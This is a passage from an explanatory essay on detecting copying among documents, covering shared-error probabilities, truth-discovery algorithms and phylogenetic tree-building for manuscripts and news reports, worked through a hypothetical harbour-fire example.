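Camps and Cafiero accept that most real texts break these rules somewhere, so they discard the places in the text that seem to violate the first four and build a simplified stemma from the rest. They think the fifth rule is slightly too strict, since a new error is still informative if some other manuscript has a different error at the same place. They would also add a rule that each manuscript must have kept at least one of its source's errors, because otherwise nothing would connect the two.

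Some of these assumptions fail for news stories. When a news agency corrects a story an hour after sending it, two authentic versions exist, which breaks the first assumption. A journalist breaks the second by combining two agencies' stories, a practice that manuscript editors call contamination. Computers break the fifth most thoroughly. A scribe copying a whole book by hand almost always made some new mistake, but a website that republishes a story automatically may change nothing. If fifty sites carry identical text, its errors may show that the sites share a common origin, but they cannot show which site copied from which.

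### How much one shared error is worth

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns the principle that shared errors are evidence of copying into a calculation for websites. Two sources each give one value for every item on a list, such as who wrote each book in a catalogue. The method compares how probable those values are if the sources are independent with how probable they are if one copies from the other.

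Let ε be the probability that an independent source is wrong about an item, n the number of equally likely false values it could give, and c the probability that a copier takes a given item from the other source instead of finding it out independently. The table uses ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8.

| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio |
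|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | ε²/n = 0.004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different values | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.0712 | 0.2 |

Two independent sources give the same true value whenever both are right. They give the same false value only if both are wrong and the second makes the same mistake as the first, which happens one time in ten when both are wrong. If one source copies the other, it does so 80% of the time, and the value they share is then right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2. The other 20% of the time, the two behave as if they were independent. They can give different values only on items the copier did not copy, so the last ratio is 1 − c.

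Each ratio multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other. A shared truth multiplies them by 1.2 and a shared falsehood by about 40, so it takes about twenty shared truths to equal one shared falsehood (1.2²⁰ is about 38). One disagreement cancels about nine shared truths.

Two pairs of sources can therefore agree equally often even though copying is probable in only one of them. Suppose each pair agrees on nine items out of ten, and the probability of copying before the comparison is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If all nine values shared by the first pair are true, the probability rises only to 0.21. If seven of the values shared by the second pair are true and two are false, the odds rise to about 290 to 1, a probability of more than 0.99. A program that measured only the percentage of matching values would give both pairs the same score.

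### Rare values and popular mistakes

A little algebra shows what the table really measures. If an independent source gives a certain value with probability p, two independent sources both give it with probability p². If one copies, the probability is cp + (1 − c)p². Dividing the second by the first gives

likelihood ratio = c/p + (1 − c).

The formula depends on how likely an independent source is to give the value, not on whether the value is true. Shared true values are usually weak evidence of copying only because most sources give them (p = 0.8 in the table), while each false value is rare (p = 0.02).

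This is why editors distrust easy slips as evidence of copying. Suppose half of all errors take the same form, perhaps an outdated figure that many people remember. An independent source then gives that form with probability 0.1, and sharing it multiplies the odds of copying by 8.2 instead of 40.2. Each of the other nine errors becomes rarer, and sharing one multiplies the odds by about 72. A program that assumes all errors are equally common will overrate the popular mistake as evidence of copying and underrate the rarer ones. Dong and colleagues include an extension of their model for uneven errors, but someone still has to know or estimate which mistakes are popular.

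Correct answers that two sources share can also be evidence of copying if the sources are usually wrong. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten sources that list the capitals of American states. Two of them are right only 20% of the time. Both correctly name Phoenix as the capital of Arizona, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 5 because sources this poor are seldom right. Both also name Atlantic as the capital of New Jersey, which is wrong and multiplies the odds by about 49. They share two more false capitals and differ on one state, and the model gives a probability of 0.00004 that they are independent. Another pair, each right 99% of the time, also agrees on four capitals, all of them correct. Each of these multiplies the odds by only about 1.01, and the probability of independence is 0.79.

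Multiplying the ratios assumes that errors on different items occur independently. If a reporter goes to the wrong warehouse, the address, the owner and the size of the building will all be wrong. Another reporter who goes to the same wrong warehouse will make the same three errors, and the model will count them as three coincidences.

### Finding copiers and errors together

The calculation so far assumes that someone knows which values are false. An editor can often see that a Latin sentence makes no sense, but a program comparing databases can't spot errors this way, because a wrong university looks just as plausible as the right one. The program might find the errors by taking a vote among the databases, but copied values would be counted more than once. It would therefore have to identify the copiers before it could find the errors it needs to detect them.

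Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with five sources that state where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy Source 3, and Source 5 adds one more mistake.

| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
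| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The method that Dong and colleagues propose estimates everything in turn and then repeats:

1. Assume at the start that all sources are equally accurate.
2. For every pair of sources, compute the probability that one copied from the other. In the first round no value counts as known to be true or false, so the calculation allows for both.
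3. Count the votes for each value, with a discount for copying. The first source counts as a full vote. Each later source counts only in proportion to the probability that it gave the value independently of the sources already counted.
4. For each item, accept the value with the highest total.
5. Estimate each source's accuracy from how probable its values now seem, and give accurate sources more weight.
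6. Go back to the second step with the new estimates, and stop when they settle.

This example uses a simpler version that leaves out the fifth step. In the first round, Sources 3, 4 and 5 agree so often that the probability of copying between them is 0.99. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three of five items, which gives a probability of 0.87. For Halevy's employer, the two votes for Google therefore count as 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87), or about 1.30, and the three votes for UW count as 1.24, so Google wins narrowly. The same discounting also gives the right answer for Dewitt's employer.

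The second round starts from these corrected values. Sources 3, 4 and 5 now share errors, so they still look like copiers. Sources 1 and 2 share only true values, and the probability of copying between them falls from 0.87 to 0.18. Google's total rises to 1.85. UW's total stays at 1.25, and a hundred more copies of Source 3 would barely change it, because each additional copy adds about a fifth as much as the one before.

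The answer for Carey's employer is still wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes and each of its two rivals has one. The fifth step corrects this. Over successive rounds, the estimated accuracy of Source 1 rises to 0.97 and that of Source 3 falls to 0.40, and in the fourth round the right answer, UCI, overtakes BEA. Weighting by accuracy without looking for copies would have made the results worse, because Sources 3 and 4 agree with a majority created by copying and so would have seemed the most accurate of the five.

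Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, stress that the program must look for copying from the first round. Otherwise a heavily copied source can win the first vote, and the program then accepts its errors as true and loses the evidence against its copiers. Even with this precaution, only the simpler version always settles on an answer. The version that accounts for source accuracy can alternate between two sets of answers, and the program then has to stop it.

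Editors face a similar circularity. They need the stemma to decide which readings are original, but they must recognise some errors before they can draw the stemma. Roelli's introduction to the handbook compares the process to a spiral, in which each pass through the manuscripts improves on the last, but concedes that an editor can also become convinced of things that have no foundation. Editors at least begin with a few errors that are obvious from the language, whereas the program's first guess is based entirely on which sources agree with each other.

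### Who copied from whom

The ratios of 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2 are the same whichever of the two sources is the copier. Accuracy can break the tie. If a website is right about 90% of the items it shares with another site but only half of the rest, it probably took the shared items from the other site. The three values that Sources 1 and 2 share give a small example. All three are true, and if one source did copy them, the model in *Data Fusion* makes it more than three times as likely that Source 2 took them from the highly accurate Source 1 as the reverse. (It also puts the probability that neither copied at 0.92.)

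Dates, where they exist, also help detect copying. Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest looking at the history of changes, since a site that repeatedly makes the same unusual updates soon after another is probably copying it. But an independent site that is slow to update may look like a copier, and a shared value that is outdated is weaker evidence of copying than one that was never true.

In this model, a difference between two sources multiplies the odds of copying by 0.2 in both directions, whichever source is wrong. An editor would learn more from the difference by considering which source has the error. If manuscript A has an error that a copyist could not have corrected, and B lacks it, this is evidence that B does not descend from A, but A may still descend from B.

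Two sources can share errors even if neither copied the other directly. This happens to A and C if B copies A and C copies B. It also happens to B and C if both copy A, and to all three if they copy a source that nobody has collected. The model compares sources two at a time, so it will probably report copying between every pair. This does little harm when counting origins, since all three sources go back to one, but it makes the discount slightly too large. In the example, Sources 4 and 5 each copied Source 3 directly at a copying rate of 80%, so the three together should count as 1.4 votes. The method gives them about 1.25 because it also treats Source 5 as a copier of Source 4.

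Dong and colleagues simulated chains of copies and hidden originals and found no loss of accuracy in the values the program chose. But a program could choose the right values and still be wrong about who copied whom. Li and colleagues' survey of truth discovery describes later methods that first look for direct copying, then use the whole network of sources to identify indirect copying.

### When the original is good

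A more serious weakness is that, according to the survey, the shared-mistake principle becomes ineffective when sources copy from an accurate one. A source that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in twenty items. If another source copies those twenty correct items, the formula multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.17, which raises a prior probability of 0.20 to 0.23.

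Failing to detect copies of a good source may not matter much if the only aim is to choose between competing values, because most of what the copies repeat is true. But when the source is wrong, every copy counts as further support for the error. Undetected copies matter more to a reader who wants to know how strong the evidence is, since each one looks like another careful source confirming the claim.

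Dong and colleagues also tested whether falsifiers could deliberately exploit the method. They added groups of falsifiers to a simulated collection of 25 honest sources, 20 of which were copiers. When the falsifiers copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them could not get a single false value accepted. When each copied only half of its values and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when one falsifier was right about everything except the planted lie and the others copied 80% of their values from it. Planting several lies at once was much harder in that last case, because each additional lie was another shared error.

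### Results on real data

The main test on real data used 24,364 listings of computer science books from AbeBooks, a website that combines the catalogues of many booksellers. The listings came from 877 bookshops and covered 1,263 books. Dong and colleagues tried to find the correct list of authors for each book, and checked their results against the covers of 100 books chosen at random.

| Method | Books with the correct author list, out of 100 |
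|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| Discounting copies, ignoring differences in accuracy | 83 |
| Weighting by accuracy and discounting copies | 87 |
| The same, with partial support from similar values | 89 |

Discounting copies helped more than any other single change. That test used only a hundred books, but in a larger comparison, majority voting and the method that used both accuracy and copying gave different answers for 143 books. When the researchers looked these up, the combined method was right for 119 and voting for 15. The program also identified ten bookshops that each seemed to have been copied by more than ten others. A vote among those ten alone was right for only 58% of the books, so bookshops evidently did not choose whom to copy by accuracy.

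This test measured only how accurate the author lists were. The program identified 508 pairs of bookshops as probably dependent, but nobody checked whether they had really copied from each other, and there is some reason to doubt it. The most common fault in the majority's answers, by a wide margin, was a missing author, and two booksellers could easily leave out the third or fourth author of a textbook independently. The standard calculation overrates popular mistakes like this as evidence of copying. Discounting such agreement can improve the answers even if no copying took place.

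*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014), a later comparison, gives more reason for caution. It tested twelve methods on a differently formatted version of the same book data. At its best settings, the method that discounts copies had the same precision, 0.9814, as one that weights sources by accuracy and assumes that nobody copies. No method was consistently the best across the tests. However, Li, Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which copy detection corrected half the errors left by majority voting or by weighting for accuracy alone. So the benefit of detecting copies depends heavily on the data, and probably on how much false information has spread by copying.

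The method also used to be slow because it compared every pair of sources on every item they shared, in every round. Li, Dong and colleagues made it a hundred to a thousand times faster, mostly by examining the rarest shared values first and stopping once the result was clear.

### A misspelt name and a wrong figure

The harbour fire offers much less material than a bookseller's catalogue, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the fire brigade sent 74 firefighters and the warehouse owner is called Tholen. The agency's story has 47 firefighters and spells the owner's name Tolen. The three reprints repeat both mistakes. The journalist who reworded the story knows the Tholen family and corrected the name, but kept the figure. The reporter who interviewed the watchman got both details right.

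The wrong figure is stronger evidence of copying than the misspelling. Anyone who hears the name over the telephone might leave out the h, so suppose one reporter in five would. Reversing the digits of 74 is rarer, so suppose one in a hundred would. With a copying rate of 80%, sharing the misspelling multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2, and sharing the figure multiplies them by 80.2. Two reprints share both mistakes, so if the odds that they are connected start at 1 to 4, the probability rises to about 0.99. These frequencies are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed quite a lot.

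The reworded article shares few phrases with the reprints, but the wrong figure still connects them. If the program treats the corrected name as an ordinary disagreement, the probability of a connection is 0.80. An editor would disregard that difference, because a local journalist could easily have corrected the name, and the probability would then be 0.95.

The wrong figure can also show that a report is partly independent of the agency's. Nothing in the agency's story would lead a reader to suspect that 47 was wrong, so the reporter at the harbour must have got 74 from somewhere else. This shows separate reporting only on the number of firefighters. The reporter could still have taken where the fire started from the agency before ringing the brigade about the rest.

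All this assumes that the reader knows the true figure. Someone with only the five articles sees 47 four times and 74 once. A majority vote would accept 47, making the four connected articles look like careful sources that agreed on the truth and the one reporter who had checked look mistaken. A reader could settle the matter by calling the fire brigade, and an assistant could do so by looking up the brigade's own statement, if it has the means.

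Even then, a shared error shows only that the error itself has a common origin. If the brigade's press officer misread the figure at a briefing, four reporters could have written it down without reading each other's work. Their reports would share a source for the number of firefighters but might have separate sources for everything else.

News reports have one advantage over manuscripts for detecting copying. All manuscripts of a work descend from one original, so the words they share by faithful copying don't show which manuscripts are most closely related. Separate reports of a fire have no original text in common, so an unusual phrase shared by two of them is evidence of copying even when every word is true, because the formula depends on rarity, not error. This matters most when the agency has made no mistakes, since unusual wording, dates and credit lines are then the only evidence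 a reader has.

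## Building a family tree from differences between documents

A shared error can connect two reports, but five reports make ten pairs, and the evidence from different pairs may conflict. For example, a rewrite may share a wrong figure with one article and a correct name with another. Editors who work with dozens of manuscripts have this problem on a much larger scale, and many now use programs, mostly borrowed from evolutionary biology, to search for the family tree that best fits all the differences together.

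The editor first aligns the texts, makes a table of the places where they differ, and decides which of those places to use. A program then infers a tree, and the editor works out where in the tree the oldest text belongs.

### From texts to a table

Alignment, or collation, puts the corresponding words of different versions side by side. Camps and Cafiero define a place of variation as a part of the text where the surviving versions, or witnesses, have competing readings. The readings are recorded in a table with a row for each witness and a column for each place of variation. The cells usually contain code numbers instead of words. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma* (Kapitan, 2025) describes a script that gives the same number to every manuscript with the same reading.

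Alignment can be hard to automate. Moors and McCollum (2025), in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree*, studied the *Martijn Trilogy*, a poem by the thirteenth-century Flemish author Jacob van Maerlant that survives in 18 witnesses. They first tried an automatic alignment program. Middle Dutch had no fixed spelling, and the program listed five variants of the poem's first word. Adding software that reduces words to their dictionary forms raised the count to six. In the end, they made their tables by hand.

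Manuscript scholars also have to distinguish omitted text from lost text. A verse that a scribe left out counts as a reading, because later copies may inherit the omission, whereas the reading is unknown if the page is lost. Search results need the same distinction, since a story's last paragraph may be missing because an editor cut it or because the retriever returned only the beginning.

In the harbour fire example, A, B and C are the three reprints, D is the reworded article, and E is the harbour reporter's article. Suppose that D's journalist worked from C rather than from the agency's own text. C has two copying errors: it gives the time of the alarm as 2.20 instead of 2.10, and the harbour master's name as Reus instead of Ruys. B has a different error, giving the number of people injured as 8 instead of 3.

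| | Firefighters | Owner | Alarm | Harbour master | Quotation | Opens with | Injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | Tolen | 2.10 | Ruys | harbour master, in full | cause | 3 | €2 million |
| B | 47 | Tolen | 2.10 | Ruys | harbour master, in full | cause | 8 | €2 million |
| C | 47 | Tolen | 2.20 | Reus | harbour master, in full | cause | 3 | €2 million |
| D | 47 | Tholen | 2.20 | Reus | harbour master, paraphrased | injuries | 3 | "millions" |
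| E | 74 | Tholen | 2.10 | Ruys | watchman | watchman | 3 | omitted |

### Choosing the places to compare

Some columns are misleading. For example, D and E agree on the owner's name only because D's journalist knew the family and corrected the spelling. Philipp Roelli and Dieter Bachmann proposed a test, described in Roelli's handbook, that can identify such columns even when nobody knows why the documents agree.

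If each change happened only once and nobody mixed sources, the changes in two columns with two readings each divide the tree into at most three parts, so the witnesses can have at most three of the four possible combinations. Owner and Alarm conflict because all four occur. A has Tolen and 2.10, C has Tolen and 2.20, D has Tholen and 2.20, and E has Tholen and 2.10. A reading in at least one of these columns must have arisen more than once. That column is most likely Owner, which also conflicts with Harbour master, while no other pair of two-reading columns conflicts. Roelli and Bachmann's method weights each column by how many others it is compatible with, but in a table this small, dropping Owner is simpler.

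Choosing better columns does not always help. Moors and McCollum began with 116 places that Verdam and Leendertz, who published a stemma of the *Martijn Trilogy* in 1918, had considered important. They used a program by Camps and Cafiero that looks for conflicts of this kind and then builds a tree from shared readings. For the ten witnesses known in 1918, the program gave a usable result only after they lowered its conflict threshold to 0.01, and the tree had two main branches, while the 1918 stemma has three. For all 18 witnesses, the program still found irreconcilable conflicts at a threshold of 0.0001. A larger table of 435 places only added more conflicts. Moors and McCollum suspect that some scribes used several sources, which no single tree can represent.

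### Distances and neighbour joining

Distance methods reduce the table to one number for each pair of witnesses, most simply the number of places where the two differ. Without the Owner column, the fire reports have these distances:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
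| E | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

A simple method, known as UPGMA, joins the closest pair, treats it as one witness, and repeats. It would join A and B first, then add C, because C's average distance from A and B is 2.5 and its distance from D is 3. The tree would then leave D outside the group, even though D came from C. UPGMA finds the right tree when all texts change at the same steady rate. News stories change unevenly, since one rewrite can change more than several reprints together.

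Neighbour joining allows for uneven rates. With n witnesses, it first joins the pair with the lowest value of

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) × d(i, j) − r(i) − r(j),

where d(i, j) is the distance between witnesses i and j, and r(i) is the total of i's distances from all the others. Subtracting the totals favours two witnesses that are far from the rest but fairly close to each other. The three lowest values here are:

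- C and D: 3 × 3 − 14 − 20 = −25
- A and B: 3 × 1 − 12 − 15 = −24
- D and E: 3 × 6 − 20 − 21 = −23

The program therefore joins C and D, even though A and B are closer together. It replaces the pair with a new point X, representing a hypothetical document. The distance from X to any other report k is (d(C, k) + d(D, k) − d(C, D)) / 2, so X is 2 from A, 3 from B and 4.5 from E. The program then repeats the calculation with these distances, pairs A with B and attaches E to the branch between the two pairs.

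The margin is so small that restoring the Owner column changes the first join. The three values become −27 for C and D, −28 for A and B, and −29 for D and E, so the program would start by joining D and E, the rewrite and the one article with a different origin. A single corrected name has this effect because D and E are both far from everything else, and the formula favours such pairs.

### The fewest changes

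Parsimony methods keep the whole table. For each possible tree, the program fills in the hypothetical documents at the branching points so that the tree needs as few changes as possible. It then selects the tree with the fewest total changes.

With all eight columns, any tree that pairs C with D needs one change for the time of the alarm, one for the harbour master's name and two for the owner's name. A tree that pairs D with E needs at least two changes each for the time and the harbour master's name, and one for the owner's name. The other five columns need eight changes in every tree, so the totals are 12 for C with D and at least 13 for D with E. Parsimony still gives the correct pairing despite the misleading column, because C and D share two slips while D and E share only one correction. Three trees tie at 12, all pairing C with D but attaching A, B and E differently, because A and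 B share no slip that would group them.

There are only 15 possible trees of this kind for five reports, so a program can check them all. For ten reports there are 2,027,025, and for 52 there are about 3 × 10⁷⁸. Teemu Roos explains in Roelli's handbook that counting the changes for a given tree is quick, but no known method can guarantee finding the best tree for more than about a dozen witnesses in a reasonable time. With more witnesses, programs start from one tree and try to improve it, and they may end with a good tree rather than the best one.

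### Compression instead of a table

Compression offers a way to avoid the table. A program such as gzip makes a file smaller by replacing repeated passages with short references to their first occurrence. If it compresses two texts together and the result is hardly larger than for one alone, the texts have a lot in common. Merivuori and Roos, in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, use the standard measure, which can be written as

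NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two texts, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both together. The numerator is the extra space the larger text takes up once the smaller one is available. Suppose one article compresses to 1,000 bytes, another to 900, and the two together to 1,100. The larger one adds 200 bytes, so the distance is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the two together compressed to 1,850 bytes, the distance would be 0.95.

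Cuts distort this measure by making copies that lack the same passage look too closely related. Suppose a complete text compresses to 1,000 bytes, and two copies are identical to it except for cuts. Both lack the same 200 bytes' worth of text, and each also lacks a different 100. The distance between the copies is about 100/700, or 0.14, while each is about 300/1,000, or 0.30, from the complete text. Merivuori and Roos found this error in the tree for an artificial set of manuscripts. News stories would be prone to it too, because editors often cut from the end. Merivuori and Roos partly corrected the error by filling each gap with words chosen at random from the other versions at the same place, but this requires aligning the texts, which compression was meant to avoid.

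Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki (2006), in *A Compression-Based Method for Stemmatic Analysis*, combined compression with parsimony. Their method, usually called RHM after their initials, divides aligned texts into segments of roughly 10 to 20 words. It measures a change by the extra compressed size of the new segment given the old one, so moving words around counts as a smaller change than replacing them. The program fills the hypothetical documents with segments from surviving versions and searches for the tree with the smallest total change. It makes small random alterations to a tree, keeps those that reduce the total, and occasionally accepts a worse tree to avoid getting stuck on one that no small alteration would improve.

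In a toy example with five versions of a four-word Latin phrase, writing out one version takes 27 bytes and the changes that produce the others take 17. Replacing "sanctus" with "beatus" takes 5 bytes. Replacing "ex" with "in" takes 3, the same as changing a small letter to a capital, which most editors would ignore. Roos and colleagues consider this the method's most serious weakness, since gzip is not a model of how scribes work. They also had to count exact copying as zero bytes, because the program sometimes produced trees in which a long passage vanished for several generations and then reappeared word for word, since those trees took fewer bytes.

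One test of the method used the legend of St Henry of Finland, which survives in 52 versions with nearly a thousand places of variation. The resulting tree contained many groups that Heikkilä had already identified by traditional methods, and some that nobody had noticed before. This result is encouraging, but it does not show how accurate the tree is, because nobody knows the legend's true history.

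### Probabilities for groupings

The methods so far return one tree, or a few that tie, and do not say how far to trust each part of it. Bayesian phylogenetics gives probabilities. It starts with a model of how often texts change and with prior probabilities for different trees, and combines them by Bayes's rule:

P(tree | texts) is proportional to P(tree) × P(texts | tree).

There are too many trees to calculate this for each one. Instead, the program moves from tree to tree, visiting each roughly in proportion to its probability. If two witnesses are closest relatives in 80% of the trees it visits, their grouping has a probability of 0.80.

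Moors and McCollum turned to this approach after the common-error program had failed. They used BEAST 2, a program from biology, and gave it the date of each witness. They assumed that a manuscript of the *Martijn Trilogy* was copied every 10 to 33 years during the poem's most popular period, from 1350 to 1450, and less often at other times. They also assumed a manuscript lasted 200 to 250 years on average. They chose these ranges so that about 7.5% of manuscripts would survive, which matches an earlier estimate for medieval Dutch works.

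Moors and McCollum ran four analyses, two on the table of 116 places and two on the table of 435. For each table, one analysis gave strong prior odds, usually 100 to 1, to the readings that Verdam and Leendertz had judged original, and the other treated all readings as equally likely to be original. Each analysis ran for 100 million steps, from which they kept 50,000 trees.

All four analyses gave an early history much like the one from 1918, in which manuscripts A and C, sometimes with B, split off from the rest. All four also paired manuscripts G and W. Erik Kwakkel had already found that one scribe copied both in the monastery of Herne, which supports the pairing. Other placements were less certain. In one analysis, just over a quarter of the trees placed manuscript F with two booklets instead of with the printed books. Much of the uncertainty comes from missing text. For example, one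 fragment preserves only about 5% of the places in the table.

The agreement with 1918 is a little less independent than it looks, at least for the smaller table, because Verdam and Leendertz had chosen its columns. The analysis of 435 places with equal odds is the better test. The results also imply that the average scribe altered between 25% and 70% of the places of variation when making a single copy, which Moors and McCollum consider suspiciously high. They suggest that their limits on copying and loss were too strict, or that the program creates too many short branches because it allows only two-way splits.

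Bayesian probabilities can also be too high. Sara Manafzadeh and Yannick Staedler warn in Roelli's handbook that analyses of real data often give nearly every grouping a probability close to 100%, and that an oversimplified model can be the cause. A probability of 0.80 is therefore reliable only if the model's assumptions about copying are sound.

### Finding the root

Most of these programs produce an unrooted tree, which shows how the witnesses connect but not where the text began. Merivuori and Roos illustrate this with four versions of a short message. "Sweety has a bird" connects to "Sweety is a bird", which connects to "Tweety is a bird", which connects to "Tweety is a nerd". Any of the four could be the original.

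Errors can show which version came first. Among the four fire reports that descend from the agency's story, A and B have the right time for the alarm and the right name for the harbour master, while C and D have both wrong. Unless somebody corrected both mistakes, the right details must have come first and the errors must have entered on C and D's side of the tree. Dates also help, because if C appeared at seven in the morning and D at eleven, C cannot have copied D, though D may have copied C.

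BEAST 2 uses dates to find the root while it calculates the tree, so a wrong date can distort the whole tree. Verdam and Leendertz treated manuscript B of the *Martijn Trilogy* as an early witness, partly because of its presumed age, but Kwakkel has since dated it more than half a century later than they did. Even a correct date applies only to the copy, and a late copy may preserve an early text. Similarly, the date on a web page may be that of its last update.

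### Lost links and surviving ancestors

A stemma shows only the part of a text's history that left traces. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated the copying and loss of manuscripts and compared the results with medieval French tales of chivalry. They estimate that up to 99% of the manuscripts are lost. Most programs put every witness at the tip of a branch, which does little harm because surviving manuscripts rarely descend directly from one another.

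With news, far more of the intermediate copies survive. A search can easily return both C and D, and neighbour joining will present them as siblings even if D was copied from C. The University of Helsinki's *Semstem* describes a method that avoids this by letting a surviving witness be the ancestor of others in the tree. The method also allows more than two branches at one point, which suits an agency story that dozens of newspapers reprint. The program estimates the contents of the lost documents, finds the most probable tree given those contents, and repeats both steps for as many rounds as the user sets.

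Documents can resemble each other because of a source that is missing from the data. Kapitan built a tree for 30 manuscripts of an Old Norse saga about the hero Hrómundur. In the tree, five manuscripts written in Iceland in the nineteenth century were closest to two that had been in Copenhagen since the seventeenth or early eighteenth century. The dates suggested that the five derived from a printed edition that Carl Christian Rafn had published in 1829, based on one of the Copenhagen manuscripts. Kapitan had not included printed books in the data. Rafn had misread the name Kára as Lára, and only these five manuscripts have the same mistake. When Kapitan added the printed editions, Rafn's appeared next to them. A set of search results can have the same gap if it includes five articles but not the press release they were based on.

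### Separate trees for separate origins

Because independent reports have no common original, most of their sentences have nothing to align with. The columns must therefore record details that a program can match across different wordings, such as figures, names, quotations, omissions and the order of the facts. The program must recognise that "47 firefighters" and "a crew of 47" mean the same thing, or its error will look like a variant. Few columns will be useful. In the fire table, only Owner, Alarm and Harbour master can affect which tree parsimony prefers, because only they have at least two reports on each side.

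A more basic difficulty is that a stemma assumes its witnesses are related. An editor can usually assume this about manuscripts of one work, but not always. Kapitan found that library catalogues listed at least two distinct versions of the saga under the same title, and analysed the manuscripts of the older version separately. Retrieved documents may be unrelated, so this has to be checked first. Tree-building methods can't check it, because they connect every document they are given. Neighbour joining gave E a branch although E took nothing from the agency's story, and it would have done the same for a document on an unrelated subject.

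Distance alone also cannot show whether two documents are related. In the seven-column table, A differs from its distant relative D in five places but from the unrelated E in only four. The connection between A and D is visible through C, which is close to both. If the search had not returned C, the rewrite would look less related to the reprints than the harbour reporter's article does.

The details the reports share give a better answer. A and E agree on the time of the alarm, the harbour master's name and the number of injured, and all three are correct. A and D share the wrong number of firefighters, which multiplied the odds of a connection by about 80 in the earlier calculation. But if the program also multiplied the odds by 0.2 for each of the five differences between A and D, it would wrongly classify them as probably independent. Anyone rewriting the agency's story could have introduced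 all five differences. Only differences that a rewriter could not have produced from the source, such as E's figure of 74, should count strongly against copying.

Retrieval therefore needs a set of separate trees and a count of origins. In the fire example, the output would be one tree of four reports and one report by itself. The count is the same whether D copied C or the agency directly, but the shape of the larger tree matters if someone wants to know which article to read first or where an error entered.

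When credits and dates already suggest a tree, testing it may be easier than searching for one. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (Bruynooghe, Blockeel and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that checks whether a proposed tree allows every reading to have started in just one document, filling in unknown readings where necessary. For the fire reports, a tree in which A, B and C copied the agency and D copied C passes this check, because 2.20 and Reus would both have started in C, and 47 with the agency.

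In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply the manuscript analogy to language models instead of documents. Their system, also called Stemma, tests whether one model derives from another, for example by further training. It selects multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. It detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. Documents are harder to test this way because a tester can compare only the text they already contain.

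Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a problem when counting origins, because one false link merges two whole trees. Twenty unrelated reports make 190 pairs, so a test with that rate would average about two false links and count about 18 origins instead of 20. A hundred unrelated reports make 4,950 pairs and would produce about 50 false links. If those links were randomly distributed, the count would be roughly half the true number.

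## How accurate reconstructed trees are when the true history is known

A program that builds family trees returns a tree even when it is wrong, and for most old texts nobody can check the result because the true history is lost. Researchers have therefore created artificial traditions, in which volunteers copy a text by hand from one another's copies while the organisers record who copied what. The University of Helsinki's *Tradition, artificial* explains that organisers try to imitate medieval conditions, for instance by choosing a language that the volunteers can read but did not grow up speaking. Copying by hand is slow, and by 2015 the largest such tradition had only slightly more than a hundred copies.

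Researchers usually test programs on three of these traditions. *Parzival* is the opening of a medieval German poem in English translation. Programs receive 16 of its 21 copies, and no volunteer mixed sources when copying it. *Notre Besoin* is part of an essay by the Swedish writer Stig Dagerman, translated into French, and has 13 copies. Both texts are about a thousand words long.

*Heinrichi*, an old Finnish poem about the death of a bishop, is the largest and hardest data set. The organisers and 17 volunteers made 67 copies, and programs receive 37 of them. The organisers also deleted passages from some of the 37, so the copies range from 1,329 to 8,135 characters, and a few combine text from two sources. This is still easier than working with real manuscripts, because the programs lack only 45% of the copies, whereas Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau estimated losses of up to 99% for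 medieval French tales.

### Scoring a tree

A program's tree contains hypothetical documents that may not correspond to any in the true tree, so one cannot simply count the correct links. Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä, in a 2009 paper on these benchmarks, used a score that avoids the problem by considering only the surviving documents, three at a time. For each document A and each pair of others, B and C, it compares whether B or C is closer to A in the two trees. Distance here means the number of links on the shortest path. The score for one triplet is

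u = 1 − ½ |sign(d(A, B) − d(A, C)) − sign(d′(A, B) − d′(A, C))|,

where d is the distance in the true tree, d′ is the distance in the program's tree, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. A triplet earns one point if both trees give the same answer, nothing if they give opposite answers, and half a point if B and C tie in one tree but not in the other. The final score is the average over all triplets.

In the true tree for the four related reports of the harbour fire, for example, the agency's story links to each of the reprints A, B and C, and C links to the rewrite D. A program might instead pair A with B and C with D, place a hypothetical document above each pair, and link the two hypothetical documents.

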